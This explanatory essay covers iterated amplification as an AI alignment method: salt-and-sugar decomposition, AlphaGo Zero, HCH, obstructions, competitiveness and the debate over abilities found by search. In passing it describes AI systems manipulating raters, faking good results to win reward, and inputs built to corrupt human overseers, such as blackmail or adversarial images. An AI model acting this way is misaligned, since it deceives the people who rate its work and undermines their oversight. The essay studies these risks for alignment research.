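# Whether iterated amplification can match unaligned AI, and the problem of inaccessible information

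## How iterated distillation and amplification works

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person could do alone or even check. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, began describing it in 2016 and developed it further at OpenAI. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an existing AI. A new AI is then trained to give the same answers by itself, and it replaces the old one in the next round. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI that tries to do what its users want. The main objection is that developers who train on results alone may end up with systems that have abilities and knowledge IDA never reaches. Part of this concern is about what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a model may have learned but which no available training gets it to report.

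### Where human feedback runs out

Machine learning needs a training signal, some measure of how good each attempt was. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a short program can count the score. No such program exists for labelling photographs or driving a car well, so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or rating the system's attempts. A single person can't set economic policy, design a transit system or guard a large computer network, and can't take in enough of the material to judge how well it was done.

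The shortage of feedback on long-term outcomes is both a practical problem and a safety problem. Someone who trained an AI on the long-run health of transit systems would have to wait ten years for new data. They could instead train it on something measurable that usually goes along with what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are. But a system that pushes hard enough on reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

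### One round, with salt and sugar

Christiano's example starts with a question-answering model, A, that cannot answer the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" A person then tries to answer it within a short time limit, and she can call A as often as she likes. She asks how to quantify water-solubility, and A's answer is to measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre and gets 360 grams. For sugar, the answer is 2 kilograms. She compares the figures and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

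This process is called amplification. A could supply every fact in the final answer but could not produce the answer alone, so the person added a plan and a little arithmetic. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions that can be answered separately and then recombined. The person and her copies of A are together called the overseer, because their joint answer trains the next model.

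The overseer is slow, though, because each answer takes several calls to A and some of a person's time. So the developers collect many questions along with the overseer's answers, and train a new model, A', to go straight from question to answer. This is called distillation. If it works, A' can compare the solubilities of salt and sugar in one step. A' then replaces A, and the person works with copies of A'. Comparing two solubilities used to take a whole decomposition, but she can now do it with a single call as part of answering a harder question, such as how to separate a mixture of salt and sugar.

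In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, A begins by answering at random. Its subanswers are useless at first, so the person answers what she can unaided, and A learns from those simple answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for A, A learns from the results, and the cycle repeats, with the overseer staying slightly ahead of the model. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate her part of the work (choosing subquestions and combining the replies) and generates most of the training data. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the rounds as successive stages, small tasks first and then larger ones, which is the easiest way to picture them. In practice, the iteration runs alongside ordinary training and takes exactly as long as the training does, as Christiano has since stressed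 to readers who imagined rounds lasting years.

For this to work, the person must be able to do very small pieces of the task and see what pieces a larger task is made of. OpenAI gives the example of network security. A person who could never defend a whole network can still split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and she can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The training questions also have to cover the subquestions, not just the questions the developers care about, or A will never have practised answering the things she asks it.

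Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, A can still learn from the overseer. The copies can also work one after another, which matters for tasks that can't be done in parallel. Each copy is trained only to answer the question it is given, so the person doesn't have to manage rivalries among them.

Her judgment both steers the process and expresses her goals. To compare two transit designs, she might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and then decide how much a risk of delays should count against a saving in money. Her goals are implicit in how she combines the answers, rather than stated in a formula. The hope is that A learns them while it learns to do the task well.

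### The same loop in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a loop of this kind to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it announced in October 2017. The program started from random moves, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The day after the announcement, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his alignment strategy.

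AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move, *p*, and an estimate *v* of who will win. Playing directly from *p* would be quick, but the program would not play very well, so it searches before it moves. It runs 1,600 short explorations of how the game might continue, using *p* to guide which moves to look at and *v* to rate the position where each exploration stops. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually picks much stronger moves than *p* does. This search plays the part of amplification. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, call it a "policy improvement operator", where a policy is any rule for turning what a system observes into what it does.

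Training is the distillation. When a game ends, the rules give a winner *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate *v* towards the actual result. The second pulls *p* towards π, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search would need a lot of computation to find. The third only discourages overfitting. The improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger.

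After forty days of training, the program reached a rating of 5,185 Elo with the search, while the same network without any search reached 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Distillation can therefore leave a model far behind the system it learned from, even when the loop as a whole is very successful.

Christiano describes the amplifier as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins", but as the forum user fig pointed out in *fig's shortform*, AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts, the fast random games that earlier programs used to estimate a winner. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's own account, lists their absence among the new features. The analogy doesn't depend on rollouts or on self-play, though people often mistake IDA for a kind of self-play. Christiano's counterexample is MuZero, which applied the same cycle of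 search and training to Atari video games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*).

These programs have the *z* in the formula, which IDA lacks. The rules of Go determine who won however badly the two sides played, so even a game of random moves provides some information. MuZero also learns from the game's rewards. In IDA, nothing outside the overseer scores the answer. If A had given a wrong figure for sugar and the person had not noticed, the wrong conclusion would have gone into the training data for A' as the right one. OpenAI says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch. In the discussion under his post, Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable. That was part of his motive for the 2018 experiments, in which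 the loop stayed stable on five toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

### HCH, the tree behind the loop

Suppose the rounds continue forever and distillation loses nothing. Each model then answers as its overseer would have, and that overseer was a person consulting copies of an earlier model. Replacing each model with the overseer it imitates leaves a person who consults people, who consult more people, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He defines it by imagining a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine.

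This definition is precise but impossible to compute directly. If every Hugh asks ten questions and the tree goes ten levels down, the bottom row alone holds ten billion Hughs, each of whom needs time to think, and the definition sets no limit on the number of levels. IDA avoids this problem by building only one level at a time. The person and her copies of A are the top of the tree, and A stands in, imperfectly, for everything underneath. Christiano and colleagues hope that the final trained model will approximate "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person, while using only the computation needed to run one model.

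### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

In the salt-and-sugar round, A' learned by imitation, meaning it was trained to predict what the overseer would say. A' can also learn from the overseer's scores. It proposes an answer, the overseer scores it (again with the help of copies of A), and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward, making high-scoring answers more likely. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but the paper predicts that many important applications will need a reward, and Christiano later named maximising the overseer's approval as his preferred approach to distillation.

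The choice between imitation and reward affects how capable the result can be. A perfect imitator is only as capable as the overseer. A model that learns from reward can find answers that the overseer would never have found but can recognise as good, just as it's easier to check the factors of a large number than to find them. In January 2016, when he defined HCH, Christiano guessed that the reward version could probably match the learning algorithm it runs on and that the version built on prediction probably could not, though he added that he didn't know. But training on reward can also produce answers that merely look good to the judge. Christiano therefore insists that the judge be the whole team of person and AI copies, because he says an unaided person won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all.

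*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method closely related to IDA, called debate. Two AIs take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the subquestions go to the debaters, each of which is defending an answer.

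### Why the result has to be competitive

Christiano wants IDA to be competitive, which means, roughly, that its systems cost about as much and perform about as well as those of developers who ignore alignment. If the safe method performed much worse, some developers would skip it to gain an advantage, and the aligned AI built by more careful developers would hardly matter. Christiano hopes that people would use IDA every time they train a system with deep learning, and would get models as good as the best being made with the data, computing power and techniques of the day. His safety goal is narrower than some readers have supposed. IDA is meant to stop an AI from intentionally doing something catastrophic, but a well-intentioned AI can still make mistakes.

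Distillation makes it conceivable that iterated amplification could match unaligned AI. Nobody has to run the tree after training, because A' is an ordinary network that takes an ordinary amount of computation to run. A' also doesn't have to break problems into the pieces the person used. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve a problem in a totally different way, treating it as a whole. They consider this important because splitting an interesting problem into independent parts is often much less efficient.

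Guesses about whether distillation can be both safe and competitive differ widely. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually yield benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learners at perhaps 50%. One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post was much more pessimistic. He considered a project that uses only distillation steps its builders can trust, and gave it a 5% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence within twice the time an unrestricted project would take, and a 60% chance within a hundred times as long. He cited no experiment, but expected a search over every possible network to beat a search over the ones people can trust.

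Even if distillation works perfectly, everything A' learns by imitation comes from a tree of small steps, each of which one person could do with a few calls to the previous model. Training on results alone has no such limit, because it keeps whatever scores well, whether or not anyone could have reached it through such steps. It may therefore produce abilities that the tree cannot.

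## What it means to match an unaligned system

In October 2016 Christiano made the worry about abilities beyond the tree precise. He asked which systems repeated amplification can eventually produce if it starts from one that does nothing, and which it can never produce.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano defines 𝒜 as the class of all policies that developers could run efficiently, which might be everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. He writes A ⪰ B when the users would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation they think might arise in practice. A⁺ is the amplification of A, in which the person can use A and any other tools she has. Christiano gives her one day and assumes that A runs in one second, so A⁺ can be far slower than A.

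A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if there is some B in 𝒜 that is reachable from A and from which C is reachable. This amounts to a chain of policies in 𝒜,

A = A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ = C, with Aᵢ⁺ ⪰ Aᵢ₊₁ at every step.

Each link corresponds to one round of IDA. Distillation produces the next policy, which must be fast enough to belong to 𝒜 and does no better than the amplified system. Christiano would ideally like every policy in 𝒜 to be reachable by a chain that starts from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

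An obstruction is a partition of 𝒜 into a lower part, 𝓛, and an upper part, 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never gives a result at least as good as a policy in 𝓗. A chain that starts in 𝓛 therefore stays there. If any policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction. Let 𝓛 contain ∅ and everything reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain the rest of 𝒜. If amplifying some A in 𝓛 gave a result at least as good as some C in 𝓗, then C would be reachable from A, and so from ∅, which would put it in 𝓛 instead. Christiano advised looking both for stronger ways to amplify and for obstructions that show where they must stop.

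Readers found problems with these definitions. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked, because one may be better at chemistry and the other at law. One reader suggested averaging over the situations users expect, but admitted this was a much weaker requirement. Another pointed out that a policy users like less may become a better one when amplified. A chain to C can pass through such a policy, so there may be no way to find the chain even if it exists.

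### The fixed point Ω

Suppose the rounds start from ∅. Since ∅ contributes nothing, ∅⁺ is what the person can do in a day with her tools. The next amplification, ∅⁺⁺, calls on the person and on ∅⁺, and the substitution that led to HCH turns it into a larger procedure that calls only on the person. The computation this procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of rounds, although its description stays short. Christiano argues that, under some simple technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which is very similar to HCH.

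If there is anything Ω can't do, there is an unreachable policy. This follows as long as another round never makes things worse and a better policy never has a worse amplification. The first policy after ∅ in any chain is then no better than ∅⁺, the second is no better than ∅⁺⁺, and so on, with Ω as the ceiling. (The reader who worried about worse policies that amplify better was in effect doubting the second condition.)

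Ω also makes obstructions easier to look for, because it removes the AI from the problem. If no arrangement of any number of people, each working for one day, could accomplish a task, then amplification can't reach a policy that accomplishes it either.

### A random function in one person's head

Christiano's clearest obstruction is artificial. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function *f*, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a string's value is to read her the string at one bit per second and hear her answer. The amplification procedure lasts *N* seconds, so *N* is 86,400 for a one-day procedure.

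Let 𝓛 contain every policy that developers could build using a lookup service for *f* that accepts strings of up to *N* bits. The empty policy ∅ is in 𝓛 because it doesn't need the service. Suppose we amplify a policy A in 𝓛. The person can hear at most *N* bits before time runs out, so the lookup service could replace everything she contributes from *f*. By assumption, the copies of A need only the same service. The amplified system can therefore run on that service too, so a fast policy that learns only from the amplified system is also in 𝓛. By induction, the policy remains in 𝓛 after any number of rounds.

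It remains to show that some policy lies outside 𝓛. Because *f* is random, its value on a string of *N* + 1 bits is independent of its values on all shorter strings. Decomposition doesn't help, because if one copy of the person listened to the first half of the string and another to the second half, their two answers would carry no information about the value of the whole. A policy in 𝓛 can only guess, and it will be right half the time. There are 2^(*N*+1) strings of that length, so its chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2^(2^(*N*+1)). Even if *N* is only 3, that is 1 in 65,536. If 𝒜 includes a policy with the true values stored in it, amplification can't reach that policy.

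The person could have finished hearing the string with one more second. She can't pass the half-heard string to a copy of herself, because her copies start fresh and exchange only messages, not brain states.

More thinking would not help either. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how far the tree can get if information isn't the limit. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* he treats the person as an algorithm that can solve exactly the problems whose solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and he assumes that the trained model is optimal. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, has the people in the tree jointly simulate a computer. To find the machine's state after a given step, a person asks copies what its state was one step earlier and what was written in the nearby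 memory, then works out the single change. The questions stay short even when the computation is enormous, since the number of the trillionth step has only 13 digits. The tree can therefore solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the people may also pass each other pointers to texts too long to read, they can solve every problem that a computer can decide at all. But they still can't find the value of *f* on *N* + 1 bits, because no computation produces it.

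Whether such a gap matters depends on what *f* is about. If *f* is only noise, nothing is lost, since other random bits would be just as good. If *f* encodes facts about the person's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable. An AI with a minimal understanding of values could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of the AI and keep it from falling behind its competitors. It could learn the rest later by interacting with people. He concedes that the AI would have to be especially conservative in the meantime or risk doing something terrible. One reader thought this risk could be catastrophic, because computers think so fast that formal control over them may not count for much.

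In the worst case, *f* encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions, and a policy that doesn't know *f* may lose out to one that does. Inaccessible information, which Christiano described later, is a more realistic candidate for *f* than a random function.

### A relativity textbook without calculus

The difficulty in Christiano's other example is a concept too big for one person. The task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but each person in the tree has one day and has never encountered calculus.

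It may be that none of them can learn the theory, because there may be nothing that anyone could show a person that would take her from no calculus to general relativity in a day. She can't pass on what she has learned so far, because the next person also starts without calculus and has only a day to read the notes. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who together have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly even though none of them understands it.

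Parts of the job can be divided among people. A mathematical proof is a long sequence of simple steps, and someone who has learned one rule can check that a line follows from the line before without knowing what the symbols describe. In Christiano's most general scheme, the people also share a large external memory and can run programs on it, so nobody has to keep a whole calculation in her head. It's much harder to see how to divide up the question of whether a paragraph on curved spacetime would mislead a student, because whoever answers it has to compare the words with the idea, and understanding the idea takes longer than the day she has.

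Hubinger's results don't settle this. If somebody already had a program that wrote the book, people who knew no calculus could certainly execute it one step at a time. But he proves only that a suitable strategy exists for each problem in the class, not that people could find it, and his problems have definite yes-or-no answers. In the comments, one reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems this hard, so the optimal models in the proofs will never exist. Another thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, but denied that complexity classes describe people well. That reader claimed to be able to solve any logical satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is a standard example of a hard problem, but not to multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as easy.

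Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), requires decomposition to work only for the sort of person who would actually supply the training data, and real developers would hire physicists for that. This deals with the problem of the textbook, but a sufficiently powerful unaligned system might use theories as far beyond physicists as relativity is beyond someone who has never seen calculus. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand, and that the usual ways of organising collaboration mostly left this obstruction unaddressed.

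### Performance, training cost and knowledge

Reachability depends on how policies behave once they exist, not on the resources needed to train them. The policy at the end of a chain with a billion links, each with its own day-long amplifications, would still be reachable. So an obstruction can show that IDA will fall behind, but proving that there are no obstructions wouldn't show that IDA keeps up.

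Hubinger separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training procedure is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. A finished system is performance competitive if it would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He expects IDA by imitation to be training competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. In the variant he examines, a person using a copy of the model also inspects each new model for deception. Training would also be uncompetitive if the models were too opaque ever to pass this inspection. The finished system's performance depends on what HCH can do.

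Christiano's standard for cost is stricter than Hubinger's. In 2018 he said he was aiming for an overhead that falls towards zero, as a proportion of the total, as the AI becomes more complex. Suppose an unaligned system costs *C* and the extra cost of alignment grows like √*C*. The overhead would be 1% for a system costing 10,000 units and 0.1% for one costing a million. Christiano would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed at a constant multiple of the unaligned system's cost, even if it only equalled that cost, and an overhead that grew faster than the cost would mean doom. A team far enough ahead might be able to spend twice as much and keep its lead, so a method that doubled the cost could meet Hubinger's standard and fail Christiano's.

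Equal knowledge is a further standard, and neither of Hubinger's terms covers it directly. Two systems could do equally well on every task they have been given while only one has the values of *f* on long strings. Once a task depends on those values, the difference in knowledge becomes a difference in performance, and putting more resources into the same amplification procedure won't remove it. A performance test can also miss a gap in what users can learn from a system, because a system may act on a fact without reporting it. Equal performance can be enough for someone who only wants the work done, but someone who has to judge whether the work is safe may need the knowledge as well.

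Not everyone thinks that an aligned system must match unaligned systems so closely. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AIs competitive with unaligned ones.

### Which rival the aligned system has to match

None of these standards specifies what the unaligned system may do to improve itself. This became a dispute in 2018, when Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* he said his long-term goal was to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. For the time being he was trying to match only two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind, called model-free, learns what to do from reward without an explicit model of its surroundings. The other plans ahead by searching and was used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's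 successor to AlphaGo Zero.

Wei Dai, who later received half the prize money for his criticisms, thought that this goal was too easy for aligned AI to meet. His first example was translation. If IDA breaks a task into pieces small enough to be safe, it may lose abilities that a human translator has but can't explain. A developer who used larger pieces would get a better but less trustworthy translator. He concluded that IDA could at best be either aligned or state of the art, depending on the size of the pieces. He also asked whether it wasn't "cheating" to let aligned AIs use techniques that their competitors weren't allowed to use.

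Christiano replied that human expertise of this kind is a useful but potentially dangerous source of data, and that it raises a separate problem. He compared it to an AI design received in a message from aliens. Anyone who wants to use that design has to deal with its dangers, whether or not they have a safe form of reinforcement learning. He granted that his definition of alignment would count learning from such a source as an alignment problem, and said he should word the definition more carefully.

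Wei Dai then argued that competing with reinforcement learning would mean competing with every type of AI. A capable agent will presumably learn to reason symbolically and carry out arbitrary computations, either inside its neural network or on an attached computer, so it could emulate any other AI design. He saw no clear line between the thinking an agent has learned to do and an AI technique that it is emulating.

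Christiano answered that he wanted to compete with "the [reinforcement learning] algorithm itself", not with everything its products might eventually do. If matching the algorithm's results requires some amount of optimisation, then doing that optimisation safely is his problem. If the finished agent later decides to build a new AI, making that AI safe is a separate problem, which the aligned agent will have to face. His suggested test was whether the same problem would arise if a secure human, or a large group of humans, stood in the agent's place. If it would, he considered it out of scope. He expected a sequence of alignment problems, one for each technique, and said he was working on only one. He said people could solve that one and still easily die because their AI failed to solve the next.

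Some limit of this sort is necessary, because otherwise a training method would have to come with a solution for every technique that anyone might invent. Christiano's test also distinguishes whether an agent is trying to help its users from whether a helpful agent can handle a dangerous invention.

The boundary is less clear during training. Suppose developers give an agent a computer, and it discovers that it earns more reward by writing and running small learning programs. The reward reinforces this habit just as it would reinforce a good opening in chess, so the habit seems to be a product of the training algorithm. Yet Christiano lists the use of external aids among the things he isn't trying to match. His 2016 definitions have no such exemption and cover every policy in 𝒜, including one that writes excellent learning programs. Probably the most defensible position is that the aligned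 agent should become as good at writing learning programs as its rival, but the training method doesn't have to guarantee that whatever those programs produce is safe.

This is no longer just a thought experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described repairing alignment failures as a natural testbed for automating alignment research. The work involves repeatedly proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix works in new situations without reducing general ability. Anthropic chose it partly because public benchmarks can measure success at, for instance, reducing deception, which makes it less likely that errors will go unnoticed by a fallible human judge. An aligned agent that invents a new way to train AI may have no such benchmark to test it with.

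Even with the line drawn there, matching the training algorithm may not be enough to keep up. If an aligned and an unaligned agent of equal ability both discover a powerful learning method whose products nobody can trust, the aligned agent has to find a safe version, go without, or take the risk. A trustworthy human would face the same choice, so the difficulty is out of scope by Christiano's test, but a rival who runs the method anyway still gets ahead. The aligned side does have an equally able agent to look for a safe version. An unaligned agent may also hesitate, since it can't be sure its successor would share its goals, but a careless human developer wouldn't be held back by that worry or by concern for safety. Christiano's limit is a reasonable way to define the problem he is trying to solve, but he wanted competitiveness so that careful developers wouldn't lose out, and solving that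 problem alone doesn't ensure that they won't.

Even with this limit, IDA must match abilities that the training algorithm finds by itself. Wei Dai's example was creative insight, in which a person thinks about a problem for hours or years before a solution suddenly appears. People can't observe the mental habits that produced the solution, so they don't know how to break the work into subquestions.

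## Abilities found by search that nobody understands

Creative insight is one case of a broader objection. Amplification seems to need a method that someone can describe, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, often couldn't say how he had found a result. Training on results doesn't need a description. The objection goes like this:

1. Training on results searches through a vast number of policies and keeps whatever scores well.
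2. Some of the policies it finds work for reasons that no series of human-sized steps can follow.
3. Amplification combines only steps that the overseer can carry out.
4. Amplification therefore either lacks these abilities or runs the same search inside itself, with all the risks of that search.

### What training on results adds

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, so its skill must have come from the search. But Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice. Language models are a harder test, because they absorb a lot of human reasoning before anyone rewards them for correct answers.

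The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *Nature* in 2025. The developers gave a model trained only to predict text mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but did not constrain the reasoning in between. They also skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began writing much longer solutions, in which it rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

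Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, doubted that gains like these are new abilities. They tested models before and after this kind of training, gave them many attempts at each problem, often 256, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models with this training did better with one attempt, but the models without it solved more problems when given enough attempts.

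A made-up case shows how both can be true. Suppose the untrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training raises the first chance to 100% and lowers the second to zero. Training has then made one ability reliable and removed another, without adding a new one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves half of them and the untrained model solves 1% on average. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model still solves half, while the untrained model's chance of solving each problem is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

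Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025) after training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. All these comparisons used fairly small models, so it's unclear how far either result applies to the largest training runs of 2026.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reward, the base model acquired its abilities by predicting text, and that training is also a search that keeps whatever scores well. Nobody chose the methods it uses or can list them. The paper's finding is mildly encouraging for amplification, though. If a correct answer already turns up once in 256 attempts, an overseer who can recognise it can pick it out, and distillation can teach the next model to give it on the first attempt. In these experiments, a program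 with the answer key identified the correct answers, whereas IDA would have to rely on the overseer.

### Insight without introspection

In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai guessed that a sudden insight comes from a search through possible solutions, which the mind guides with frameworks it has built and tested for thinking about the problem, along with other rules of thumb.

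Christiano at first treated insight as the same problem as translation, which he had already set aside as a matter of learning from human experts. Wei Dai then restated the problem without the experts, arguing that reinforcement learning will presumably match people at problems that require creative insight without copying anyone. Amplification has to compete with that, even though its overseer still can't identify her own rules of thumb.

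Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can learn to behave creatively, so can amplification that starts from a small core. The overseer can have the system run the whole search inside the amplification step, which makes amplification "structurally identical to RL". The system then no longer depends on her knowing how to find the answer, so her inability to introspect doesn't matter. But he said this was clear only if you don't care about alignment. The hard part is searching without introducing optimisation for something harmful.

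This answers, or at least greatly weakens, the claim that amplification combines only steps the overseer can carry out. A person who could never think of a proof can still ask for ten thousand candidates and have each one checked, and asking is a step she can carry out. But this means Christiano accepts the other half of the dilemma, in which amplification runs the same search as its unaligned rival and has to make that search safe.

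William Saunders, who posts as William_S, thought an exhaustive search would probably find a harmful solution that happened to pass an imperfect check. He said human creativity is protected against this because people's rules of thumb lead them towards useful and harmless ideas, and because nobody can consider very many ideas. As he understood it, Christiano's approach was to extract whatever rules people can state, limit the search and accept worse solutions. Wei Dai doubted that such a system could compete with an AI trained in a series of increasingly complex virtual environments and allowed to develop its own rules.

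### Learning to search in stages

Wei Dai couldn't see how exhaustive search and reinforcement learning were structurally identical, since exhaustive search takes exponentially long and reinforcement learning presumably doesn't. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which alternates search and training and never has to explore the whole tree. Saunders explained how amplification could also avoid a full search by starting with small problems.

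Suppose each problem is to find the one 40-bit string that passes a test, and that the test changes from problem to problem. There are 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion. The overseer begins with strings that lack only their last ten bits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to finish such a string, and she has the system try them all and record whether any of them passes. After training on many of these records, the next model can judge in a single step whether a 30-bit opening can be completed to pass the test. In the second round, she starts from 20 bits. The system tries the 1,024 ways of extending the string to 30 bits and uses the model to judge each. By the fourth round, she starts from an empty string.

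The finished system solves a new problem in four steps. It chooses the best of 1,024 openings, then the best of 1,024 ways to extend it, and so on, for a total of 4,096 evaluations. Training would take about 4 billion evaluations, with a million practice questions in each of the four rounds. Exhaustive search would take 268 times as many evaluations as training to solve one problem.

The models don't need to be perfect either. Suppose they never reject the right opening but approve one in a hundred wrong ones. The system would then follow about 11 openings after the first choice, 116 after the second and 1,190 after the third, which takes roughly 1.3 million evaluations in total. If the models approve everything, the total goes back up to 1.1 trillion.

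This happens when a partial solution gives no hint of whether it can be completed. For example, if a lock opens only when all 40 switches are right, a setting with 39 correct switches behaves exactly like one with none. Saunders mentioned cryptographic hashes, functions that scramble their input so that similar strings give unrelated outputs. But reinforcement learning also gets no useful reward from a lock like this, and people can't open it by insight. Christiano was content for amplification to fail wherever reinforcement learning fails.

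Wei Dai's counterexample was a problem in which a model can learn something that the larger search can't use. The task is to find a string *s* that, together with a given string *t*, satisfies a fixed condition. Suppose the model has learned that the first bit of *s* almost always depends on whether *t* has an odd or even number of ones. This roughly halves the work on strings of the length it trained on. The overseer, working with copies of this model, then has to find a string that is one bit longer. She asks one copy to search the strings that begin with 0 and another to search those that begin with 1. Both copies have a good rule for choosing the first bit, but she has already chosen it for them, so each does a full search and she never learns that the rule exists.

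Saunders suggested that she also ask, before starting on a branch, how likely the search there is to succeed. A model trained on that question could use its rule to shorten the average search, though the worst case would be as bad as before. AlphaGo Zero uses its estimate of who is winning in the same way. Wei Dai replied that this works only for the kinds of rules she has anticipated, and might not work if the model instead runs some algorithm on *t* that produces a list of good guesses.

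Saunders answered that not every rule has to carry over to larger problems, as long as enough do to keep the search growing. The first AlphaGo didn't learn every rule of thumb that expert players used, only enough to guide its search. He also thought some networks might learn to apply the guessing algorithm to longer strings directly. But he granted that, within some range of ability, an unaligned agent might solve a problem that an aligned agent can't.

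Iterated amplification is most likely to lose an ability that a model can use on problems of one size but can't describe, and that the overseer's standard questions don't elicit. In Go, it was enough to ask which moves look promising and who is winning. Nobody has shown that a similarly short list of questions would be enough for scientific research.

### How much the overseer may see

Translation is different because people can already do it. A good translator who reads a whole letter notices that a literal version of one sentence would sound cold. If each person in the tree sees only two or three words, none of them can notice this. The obvious remedy is to show somebody the whole letter, but Christiano hesitates to do this for security reasons.

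Some inputs might corrupt the person who reads them. Saunders's examples include a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat and a picture designed to fool human eyes the way specially altered images fool neural networks. Once one copy of the overseer is corrupted, it can pass the attack on to others, and having more copies makes it more likely that one of them will meet such an input. Saunders won $2,000 of Christiano's prize for an essay distinguishing two kinds of overseer that readers had been confusing.

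An overseer with large inputs, which he called high-bandwidth oversight, gets between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever she can of a request in ordinary language. An overseer with small inputs can look only at items from a fixed, finite list, and passes everything else to her copies without seeing it. Christiano had guessed that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of about seven words.

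Developers could give an overseer every item on a finite list in advance, record her responses, and then replace her with a lookup table of them. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a huge assembly of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that overseers who see only small inputs could do it.

IDA had been attractive partly because the AI would pick up common sense by learning to reason as people do. An overseer who sees only small inputs can't use any of the knowledge she would bring to a whole letter. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, and the AI would learn from those steps. Christiano conceded that such an overseer won't match people directly at some tasks. For translation, he hoped the system could work out how to consult human translators safely.

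Christiano also thought that small pieces can do more than they seem to. In a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, two players argue about what a picture shows, and the judge can't see it. One says it's a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees beside the left ear. When the players disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and he took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, however, and the game relies on the judge being able to settle the argument by checking a pixel. It isn't clear what the judge could check in a dispute over whether a sentence sounds cold.

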